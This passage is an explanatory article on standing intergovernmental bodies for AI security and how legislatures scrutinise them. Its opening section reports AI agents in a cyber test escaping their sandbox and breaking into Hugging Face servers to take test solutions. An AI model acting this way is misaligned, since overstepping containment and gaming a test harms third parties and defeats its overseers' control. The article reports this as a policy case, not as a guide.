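# Standing intergovernmental bodies for AI security and their oversight by parliaments

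## What a standing intergovernmental body for AI security is

A standing intergovernmental body for AI security is an organ that two or more governments create, and keep running after its founding meeting, to protect against serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Such harms include cyberattacks, help with making weapons, theft of AI models and loss of human control over them. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which are mostly built by private companies rather than states. "Standing body" is not a legal term. Governments use names such as dialogue, network, channel and partnership fairly loosely, and an arrangement's name is a poor guide to what it can do.

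### Why governments want to cooperate

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how good its models were at cyberattacks and had weakened their usual refusal to carry them out for the test. The models were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a way onto the internet, inferred that the test solutions might be on the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were responsible, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*.

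The incident crossed borders even though the attacker and victim were both American companies that could talk to each other directly. Hugging Face did its forensic work with a Chinese model because the safeguards on the American models it tried first blocked the attack code it needed to analyse (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). OpenAI also reported the events to the European Union's AI regulators, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

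If AI agents got into a rival country's sensitive infrastructure, that country could mistake the incident for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no such attack was under way. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked it, according to the American and Chinese experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Another reason for cooperation is that even rivals have much the same interest in stopping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to non-state actors, a danger that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has raised, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI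 dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for being able to reach a competent person at the other organization quickly, but a weaker one for a permanent body with powers over states or companies. The two firms and outside investigators worked out what had happened, and the published accounts don't mention any intergovernmental body being involved.

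### Four tests

An arrangement counts as a standing body if it passes all of these:

1. It has a continuing mandate. The governments have given it its job indefinitely, or for a period they can renew, and nobody has to agree afresh before each meeting that it should exist.
2. Its members are states, and one can list them.
3. Some organ of it (a council, a committee, a staffed office) meets or acts between summits, without waiting for presidents or prime ministers.
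4. It has a task of its own, something one could catch it failing to do.

A summit is not a standing body, because it ends when the leaders go home, and neither is the declaration they leave behind. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That principle may matter a good deal, but it has no staff to check whether either army keeps to it. The two leaders also favoured some minimal safeguards for AI. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that when Trump was asked what these would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions.

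A dialogue is harder to classify. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (super intelligence is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI), which was to meet by November. It has two named members and may well meet repeatedly, but so far it has no task beyond exchanging views and no organ that works between ministers' meetings.

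The United States and China have set up a firmer arrangement for trade than for AI. Their Board of Trade has to settle tariff cuts on 30 billion dollars' worth of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials held its first meeting by video on 13 November, six days before the leaders met, and it has a working group on agriculture, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. The two governments know how to set up a body, so their AI dialogue must be loose for some other reason.

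A hotline has members and a continuing purpose, but nobody meets and its only task is to deliver messages. The first was the Direct Communications Link of 1963 between Washington and Moscow. Each side agreed to deliver the other leader's messages promptly to its own head of government, according to *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). The American view at the time, which FAS's *Hotline* reproduces, was that the link should generally be kept for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

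Networks of agencies don't meet the membership criterion because their members are offices rather than states. These offices include AI security institutes, the state bodies that test advanced AI models (some countries call theirs safety institutes). A network can have regular meetings, a programme of work and a secretariat, and can look just like a standing body from outside. But the head of a testing institute can't usually commit the state to anything, and a new minister can withdraw the institute by letter. Much of what exists in late 2026 is either a network of this kind or a dialogue.

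### How a hotline turns into a body

A hotline can easily become a standing body without anyone noticing. In an invented example, an AI agent from a company in the country of Maren gets into a hospital network in the country of Tolva, and the two interior ministers then set up a telephone hotline between their duty officers. The hotline rings twice in its first year, and both times the officer who answers cannot tell whether the message matters, so each minister staffs the line with engineers day and night. When the engineers ask what they should report, the ministers give them a mandate by signing a two-page note that defines an incident and tells them to notify the other side within 24 hours and keep a common log. Under the same note, the engineers meet every March to review the log and propose changes to the definition. With this review cycle, the arrangement no longer needs a minister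 to keep it going, and it passes all four tests. Nobody has announced a new institution, so a member of Tolva's parliament who wanted to object would have trouble identifying when to do so.

The nearest real case is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 to have experts study the idea, and their foreign ministers signed the agreement on 15 September 1987. The proposed centres would pass on information in normal times as well as in a crisis, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes an always-open, secure channel for messages about arms control treaties, with technical staff at the American end. Representatives of the centres must meet at least once a year. The agreement has no end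 date, but either side can withdraw with 12 months' notice.

The nuclear risk reduction centres have outlasted the Soviet Union, one of their founders. Russia inherited the Soviet centre, and the two foreign ministries marked the twentieth anniversary together in the State Department's *Joint Statement on the 20th Anniversary of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (2007). Since the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) took effect, the centres have also had to carry notice, at least 14 days ahead, of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. Still, this is about the most limited form a standing body can take, because each government staffs its own centre as it sees fit and the yearly meeting is their main joint activity.

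People often propose the centres as a model for AI. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees merit in this but also one large limit. In arms control, the state that sends a notice is also the one carrying out the launch or exercise, so it knows the facts. In an AI incident, a private company has the facts, and some recent incidents came to light only because the companies reported them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. An engineer in Maren with no right to question the company would have little to tell the other government.

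### The ladder of powers

A body can pass all four tests and still be very weak. How strong it is depends on what its founding instrument (the text that creates it and sets its members, tasks and powers) allows it to do. One can arrange the possible powers roughly by how much a member state gives up:

1. Exchanging information. Members tell each other what they choose to tell. Bessent expected the American and Chinese sides to trade best practices for testing models before release, The Straits Times reported.
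2. Joint testing. Experts from several members examine the same model together, or run the same tests separately and compare results. Somebody has to give them access to the model, which means a willing company or a law.
3. Issuing alerts. In the simple version a state warns the others through the body, as the US–China incident channel is meant to allow. In the stronger version the body's own staff decide to warn, and then they can embarrass a member that would have preferred silence.
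4. Setting standards. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, summarises, states must assess the safety of nuclear installations before construction and throughout their life, and must hold meetings to review one another's reports. The states do the checking at home themselves.
5. Inspecting. People who answer to the body go into a laboratory or data centre and look. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear sites.
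6. Binding members. The body takes a decision under powers that its founding instrument gave it (a delegated decision), and the members have a legal duty to follow it, including, if the rules allow majority voting, those that voted against. The UN Security Council can do this to every member of the United Nations.

Real bodies skip rungs, and the order is only approximate. Joint testing can be harder for a state to accept than passing on an alert, if the state wants to keep the model secret. The ladder is useful mainly for locating disagreements. At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. His proposals reach the fourth rung, and perhaps the fifth, depending on what "verification" would involve.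 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to concentrate on sharing best practices, which is the first rung.

### Who commits the state, and how

The executive governs the state and consists of the president or prime minister, the ministers, and the departments and agencies under them. The legislature, a parliament or congress, makes laws, approves spending and questions the executive. Diplomats, intelligence services and AI security institutes belong to the executive. In practice, therefore, the executive nearly always represents its country in an intergovernmental body, and the legislature deals with that body from outside.

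The body's founding instrument may be binding or non-binding. A binding agreement creates duties under international law, and a state that breaks it commits a legal wrong. A non-binding arrangement records what governments intend, and a government that breaks it loses trust and perhaps suffers some embarrassment. An instrument's title does not determine whether it is binding. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a written agreement between states that is governed by international law is a treaty whatever its name. The hotline of 1963 rests on a "memorandum of understanding", yet the State Department's *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding* (1963) appeared in the official American series of treaties and other international acts, with a date of entry into force. Lawyers examine the wording to judge whether the parties meant to bind themselves. "Shall"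 and a clause on entry into force suggest that they did, while "intends to" suggests that they did not. In American usage, a "treaty" is normally an agreement that goes to the Senate, but international law also counts binding agreements that presidents conclude by other routes.

A representative's signature sometimes binds the state at once. If the text provides for ratification, the full duties begin only after the state has formally confirmed its consent, and the legislature can vote in the months between. (In the United States, strictly, the president ratifies treaties after the Senate consents, although people say that the Senate ratifies them.) Both the 1963 memorandum and the 1987 agreement on the nuclear centres entered into force on the day they were signed, so legislatures had no time to vote between signature and entry into force.

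Authorisation is the domestic legal step that allows a government to commit the state. It can be a vote on the particular agreement or an older statute that permits agreements of that kind, and for some agreements the executive's constitutional powers are enough. Scrutiny is a legislature's examination of what the government has agreed or is doing, whether or not the legislature has the power to stop it. Either can happen without the other. A legislature may question ministers every year about a body it never voted on, or approve a founding treaty and never ask about it again.

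### Why foreign affairs usually fall to the executive

Ministers conduct foreign policy partly because they inherited the job from kings, who made war and treaties. There are also serious arguments for this arrangement. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that laws fixed in advance are a poor guide to dealing with foreigners, because so much depends on what the foreigners do, and that those in charge must largely be trusted to use their own judgment. John Jay added in the *Federalist* essays of 1788 that negotiations sometimes need secrecy and speed, which large assemblies are bad at. Other states also want to know who can speak for a country, so international law presumes that its head of state, head of government and foreign minister can.

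These are good reasons to let an official respond when an AI agent has got into a foreign power grid, but weaker reasons to leave the legislature out when governments found the body that employs the official. The agreement on the nuclear centres was signed 22 months after the Geneva summit, which left time for a legislative debate even during the Cold War. The executive also cannot always act alone on AI. In the European Union, the duty to report serious AI incidents comes from legislation, the AI Act, and Bastians and Herbosch argue that it covered the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones. A government may be able to set up an incident channel without its legislature and still need the legislature to pass a law requiring incidents to be reported.

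## The bodies and channels governments have set up

Governments made most of their AI security arrangements within the past two years, and about half of these join only two countries. Few pass all four tests: a continuing mandate, states as members, an organ that works between summits, and a task the body could fail at. AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, clearly passes all four, but its AI work is about building military AI rather than protecting against it. The United States and China have one of the loosest arrangements, although a misreading between them would be the most dangerous.

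### Cooperation between testing institutes

The main forum for government testing institutes is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It goes back to the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That November the institutes met in San Francisco and launched the network under its first name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

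By the end of 2025 the network's old name no longer fitted, because the British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its title and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The members adopted the present name in December 2025, and the British institute became the network's coordinator. The new name refers to measurement instead of safety, so people can reasonably blame the network for measuring badly but not for models that turn out to be unsafe.

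The members have run at least three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and its tendency to make claims that a supplied text didn't support. In the second, in early 2025, the members tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the grades given by AI systems didn't always match those given by humans. The third exercise, later in 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks involving AI agents. The members focused more on how to run such tests than on how the models scored.

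This is joint testing, the second rung of the ladder of powers, but in an easy form. The models in the first two exercises had open weights, which anyone could download and run, so no company had to grant access and no government had to decide which foreigners could have it. The exercises were also research on models that were already public, and nobody was deciding whether a company could release one.

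The network has a continuing mandate and a recognisable task, and it meets between summits. Like other networks of offices, it does not meet the membership criterion, which is a practical weakness as well as a formal one. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary renamed the American institute and gave it a new emphasis on standards and competitiveness, without needing the consent of the other governments.

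Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a memorandum of understanding with Australia's assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, in Canberra on 25 May 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The two countries' institutes are to share what they learn about frontier models, including their use in cyberattacks, and develop good practice for testing them. They may also exchange staff. In British practice, a memorandum of understanding is normally non-binding.

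The partnership with Canada is older. The two governments first announced it in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The renewal covers work on AI security standards that each country can recognise, better arrangements for sharing information, and regular technical exchanges on capabilities, risks and testing methods. Much of the wording is cautious. For instance, the two sides will be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and it would be hard to show that either had failed to do so.

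The part on information is more concrete. The two governments may share sensitive reporting through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", the channels of the intelligence partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Those countries have exchanged secrets for decades and already have secure systems and rules for handling them. If the British institute discovered how to get a model to help with a serious attack, it could warn the Canadian government without publishing the method. Outsiders, including most members of both parliaments, would be unlikely to learn of the warning. The Cabinet Office doesn't specify which kinds of finding would be shared this way or who would decide.

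According to published accounts, neither bilateral agreement has a named committee, a deadline or a duty to report. The agreements are stronger than the network on membership because governments back them, but weaker on having an organ because the work consists of two institutes keeping in touch.

### Defence and supply chains

Defence ministries also cooperate on AI, mainly to use it themselves. On 24 August, Ukraine's president and the British prime minister issued a *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) to develop "next-generation, AI-enabled armed forces". The two governments plan to build models together and set up secure ways of sharing data and computing power. Companies are to take part too, as are universities, which will work on subjects such as autonomy and cyber security.

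The leaders put "senior Defence leads" in charge of delivery, which goes further than many such texts, but the leads aren't a committee and have no meeting schedule. Further arrangements were to follow "within the next few months". The *Joint Declaration of Intent* ends by ruling out any legally binding obligation. Whether the partnership becomes a standing body therefore depends on those later arrangements, which may be much less visible than the declaration.

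Only a small part of this is AI security in the sense of protecting against serious harm from AI. The clearest example is "joint assurance", which means checking that a military AI system does what its users intend. A shared assurance team could become valuable, because an army at war has strong reasons to field a system before anyone has checked it properly. But the team would answer to the same defence leads who want the system delivered.

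AUKUS has much more structure. The three governments announced it in September 2021, chiefly to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. In 2022 they described a hierarchy of senior officials, joint steering groups and 17 working groups. Eight of the working groups dealt with advanced military capabilities, a field that includes AI and autonomy. In April 2023 the three countries held a trial at Upavon in southern England in which their drones and ground vehicles worked as one swarm to find and track military targets. They exchanged AI models during the trial and retrained some while the drones were flying.

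AUKUS has a continuing mandate, three member states, groups that meet without the leaders, and tasks it can clearly fail at. Its AI work rests on political statements, whereas its submarine work rests partly on binding agreements about nuclear information. On AI, the groups can recommend and organise but can't bind a member. In September 2026 Britain and the United States also agreed on a separate partnership on AI and autonomy, which covers some of the same subjects as AUKUS and includes two of its three members.

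Pax Silica, a US initiative launched in December 2025, covers the supply chains behind AI, such as chips, minerals and energy. According to A News, a Turkish broadcaster, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026 with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Financial Times, which A News cites, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

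The signatories of Pax Silica agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation and security. If these groups meet regularly, Pax Silica will have an organ and could pass all four tests. The groups would mainly work on keeping friendly countries reliably supplied with equipment. That work is relevant to some dangers, such as the theft of sensitive technology, but does little about a model that escapes from its test environment.

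### The United States and China

The US–China dialogue on AI began slightly before the two leaders announced it. On 24 September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry disclosed that the two sides had held a first session during their latest round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired the session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Both men run the trade negotiations, and the AI dialogue is so far part of them.

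The American text on the dialogue appeared in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), published on the night of 25 September. China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
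| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

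The differences are small. According to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The wording probably reflects Trump's taste more than a disagreement about scope, although somebody could in principle later argue that an ordinary AI failure isn't a "super intelligence" incident and needs no warning.

More seriously, neither text defines an incident, sets a time limit for a warning, lists what a warning should include or names an office at either end. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. The specialists VOA interviewed gave different answers. Paul Triolo thought that an AI agent getting into websites without permission in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think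 tank, expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A cross-border break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold, but quite possibly not Chan's.

The negotiators apparently knew about the gaps. A person involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television. The commentator's own list of unsettled questions includes what "major risk" means, which events a government must report, how soon it must report them, and what should happen if it doesn't. Agreement on those points would give the dialogue a specific task by which its success or failure could be judged.

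UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the November session for the 27th and were preparing it through the trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. There is no public confirmation that it took place, although the two governments could have met without announcing it, much as they disclosed the first session only afterwards. UDN also gives a looser version of the September promise, which required only that the next round fall in the last quarter of the year. A December session would be on time under that version but late under the wording of the two official texts.

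The incident channel was probably not working by late November. In a speech earlier that month, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that Trump's trip to Asia the following week produced more agreements to keep talking than concrete changes. Back in Washington, Trump promised "joint guardrails" with Xi but set no date for negotiating them.

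The main evidence for the Shenzhen understanding on AI in military decisions is a television interview with Bessent, reported by Rediff. The Chinese version, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. The White House had not published its account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

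The US and Chinese armed forces are working on a separate crisis channel. The September agreement included faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and a working group of defence officials met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, adds that Beijing suspended an earlier line in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since.

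That history suggests that a government could stop answering the AI channel just when the other side most needs an answer. Officials would also have to choose between two channels. If an AI agent got into a computer at a naval base, they would have to decide whether to treat the intrusion as an AI incident or a military crisis, perhaps before they knew whether anyone had sent the agent. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, speaking to VOA, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is sensible, but a government whose computers are under attack may be unable to draw it in the first hour.

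#### The Board of Trade for comparison

The Board of Trade has at least started work. After its first meeting on 13 November, its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The officials discussed market access and farm regulations but announced no tariff changes and no date for another meeting. The board has yet to show that it can settle anything.

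The comparison is a little unfair to the AI dialogue, which was only two months old in late November and had already met once. The board came out of the leaders' summit in May, as The Straits Times notes, and took about six months to hold its first meeting. If the incident channel still has no staff and no definition of an incident by next spring, lack of time will be a less convincing explanation.

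The more lasting difference is that anyone can check whether the tariffs have fallen, while it would be hard to show that an exchange of views had failed. The AI dialogue also depends on the trade talks for its chairmen and meetings, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. A serious quarrel over chips could leave the AI dialogue without chairmen or meetings even if both governments still wanted to discuss incidents.

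Triolo told VOA that technical staff in existing safety institutes could run the channel, and that whether it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Using such staff would separate the work from tariffs. But testing engineers have less access to a president than Bessent has, and Sisson wants news of an incident in nuclear command systems to reach the leaders quickly. The two countries may need both engineers who understand the message and a minister who can get it to the leaders.

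China and Australia are setting up a similar dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications. Premier Li Qiang and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese agreed to it in Beijing in late November, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. The dialogue could report to the two prime ministers' annual meeting, which they have already agreed to hold in 2027. The governments have announced no body to run it and no task beyond exchanging views. The dialogue is notable mainly because Australia also belongs to AUKUS and Pax Silica, both of which exist partly because of worries about China.

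### Arrangements with wider membership

The United Nations has the most formal arrangement. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The dialogue is open to all UN members, and the resolution scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

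The panel does well on three of the tests because it has a continuing mandate, works between meetings of leaders, and has to report every year. But its members serve as individuals and can't speak for their governments. States do take part in the dialogue, but it is a yearly conference with no organ that acts between sessions. Together, the two come close to a standing body at the lowest rung of the ladder. The UN Secretariat supports both, which gives them more staff than most of the other arrangements have. The resolution limits both to non-military AI, so they can't examine, for example, the danger of an AI system interfering with nuclear command.

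China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. Li Qiang announced the proposal at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and suggested the city as the headquarters. A main aim was to help developing countries gain access to AI. An organization with a charter, a council and a headquarters would easily meet the structural tests. Whether it would count as an AI security body depends on the work its members gave it, which might be mostly training, infrastructure and shared technology.

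The Paris Declaration covers security in more detail than any of these. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

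The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and they gave the network of testing institutes a role in making results comparable. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing tools and stress test results. Developers promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

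The declaration is much less definite about institutions. The signatories saw value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they did not create one. The declaration has no standing body, and its members include both states and companies, so it fails at least two of the tests.

The declaration could still lead to a standing body. Somebody will have to maintain the repository and decide what belongs in it, and a rapid alert system, which the signatories call essential, needs people on duty. If the nine governments appoint those people, the mechanism may take shape through staffing decisions, as the invented hotline between Maren and Tolva did, without a second declaration.

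Other meetings have added little. EU and UK leaders met in Brussels on 20 November, but the security and defence passages of the Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) contain no AI commitment. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a binding treaty that provides for a conference of its parties, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than security.

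### How the arrangements compare

The table leaves out the UK–US partnership on AI and autonomy and China's proposed organization. It includes the Board of Trade for contrast.

| Arrangement | Members | Founding text | Legal status | Organ | Secretariat | Highest power held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Testing bodies from nine countries and the EU at its launch | Seoul statement of intent, May 2024; launch in November 2024 | Non-binding | Meetings of the institutes | None of its own; the British institute coordinates | Joint testing |
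| UK–Australia memorandum | Two governments, acting through their institutes | Memorandum of 25 May 2026 | Non-binding, by British practice | None named | None | Exchanging information |
| UK–Canada partnership | Two governments, acting through their institutes | Partnership of 2024, renewed on 13 October 2026 | Apparently non-binding | Regular exchanges planned | None | Exchanging information |
| UK–Ukraine AI partnership | Two states | Declaration of 24 August 2026 | Expressly non-binding | Senior defence leads | None named | Joint development and assurance, planned |
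| AI work under AUKUS | Australia, UK, US | Leaders' statements since September 2021 | Non-binding for the AI work | Steering and working groups | None of its own | Joint trials |
| Pax Silica | US and nine partners in the November declaration | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | Apparently non-binding | Working groups planned | None named; the US leads | Coordinating policy |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Two states | Parallel statements of September 2026 | Apparently non-binding | None of its own; uses the trade talks | None | Exchanging views; alerts once the channel works |
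| US–China Board of Trade | Two states | Understandings between the leaders in 2026 | Not stated | Board and agriculture group | None announced | Negotiating tariff cuts |
| China–Australia AI dialogue | Two states | Joint statement, November 2026 | Apparently non-binding | None announced | None announced | Exchanging views |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Resolution; creates no duties to act on findings | Panel; yearly conference | UN Secretariat | Publishing assessments |
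| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Declaration of 9 November 2026 | Apparently non-binding | None | None | None yet |

None of the AI arrangements in the table includes a power to inspect companies or to bind a member that disagrees. The strongest power in use is joint testing, carried out by a network whose members can't commit their states. Almost none of the arrangements has its own staff, so each government can still keep an embarrassing incident to itself.

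Britain takes part in at least eight of these arrangements, including its partnership with the United States, and its institute also coordinates the testing network. Much of the apparently broad international cooperation therefore relies on one office in London. This is efficient as long as Britain remains interested and keeps funding the institute.

Suppose the British institute discovered that a widely used model could be made to attack hospital networks. It could tell Canada through Five Eyes channels and Australia under the memorandum, and it has close contacts in Washington. It could also tell Japan, France and Kenya through the testing network, but the network's texts are non-binding and give them no right to be told. China would depend on someone in the United States or Australia to pass the warning on, and the American channel for doing so was probably still being set up in late November.

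## Binding agreements and the approval of legislatures

Most of the arrangements described so far rest on declarations and memoranda, so legislatures have had little to vote on. A body with stronger powers would need a treaty. If a government promises to admit foreign inspectors or obey a majority vote, the other members will want that promise to be binding before they rely on it.

Treaty-making follows much the same order everywhere. Governments negotiate a text, usually in private, and their representatives sign it. Each government then obtains whatever approval its constitution requires and ratifies the treaty, which enters into force once enough states have ratified it. Legislatures usually consider a treaty after signature, when the wording is fixed, so most can accept or refuse it but can't rewrite it.

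The procedures are easiest to compare using a single example. Suppose governments have negotiated a treaty creating an AI Incident Agency, with a council of member states and a staff of sixty. Members must report serious AI incidents to the agency within 24 hours, and its inspectors may visit companies that build frontier models.

### The United Kingdom

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers that passed from the monarch to the government. Since 2010, Part 2 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act has required them to give Parliament a chance to object before they ratify. The agency treaty would go through these steps:

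1. A minister publishes the treaty and lays it before both Houses with a memorandum explaining it.
2. Parliament has 21 sitting days in which to object. Only days on which both Houses sit count, so this takes five or six weeks in an ordinary part of the year and much longer if it runs into the summer recess.
3. If neither House passes a resolution against ratification, the government may ratify.
4. If only the House of Lords, the unelected chamber, objects, the minister has to explain in writing why the treaty should be ratified anyway, and the government may then go ahead.
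5. If the House of Commons objects, the minister has to give the same kind of explanation, and another 21 sitting days begin in which the Commons can object again.

In theory, the Commons can delay a treaty indefinitely by repeating its objection. But the Act guarantees neither a debate nor a vote, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. In the Act's first fifteen years, the Commons never voted to block a treaty. In January 2024, the Lords voted by 214 to 171 that ministers should not ratify the asylum treaty with Rwanda until its safeguards were working. Ministers ratified it that April.

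A minister who considers a case exceptional can ratify a treaty without waiting for the 21 days, as long as neither House has already voted against it. The minister has to tell Parliament why, but can do so afterwards. The government used this route in July 2022 for the protocols admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO. A treaty founding an AI Incident Agency in the weeks after a serious attack would be another obvious candidate. Haste would be harder to justify in that case, because the agency might outlast the emergency by decades.

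The Act also has a gap that matters for small security bodies. Because it regulates ratification, its 21-day period would not begin if Britain joined an incident centre by a treaty that took effect on signature, as the American agreements on the hotline and the nuclear centres did.

The Lords Constitution Committee concluded in 2019 that the procedure was limited and flawed, and recommended a committee devoted to treaties, which the Lords now have. In January 2024 the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee called for a treaty committee in the Commons too, and for a stronger say for MPs before ratification. Governments of both main parties have shown little interest in changing the Act.

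Parliament has far more power when a treaty requires a change in domestic law. A treaty doesn't change British law by itself, as the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Miller* (2017), the case about leaving the European Union. Until Parliament passed an Act, an international agency's inspectors would have no special right to enter a London laboratory, and companies would have no legal duty to report incidents. Ministers need a majority for such a bill, and MPs can amend it. Governments normally get the legislation passed before they ratify the treaty. But if the treaty only committed the British AI security institute to exchange test results with its counterparts, it would probably need no legislation.

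### The United States

American presidents can make binding agreements by three routes, which differ mainly in whose votes they need.

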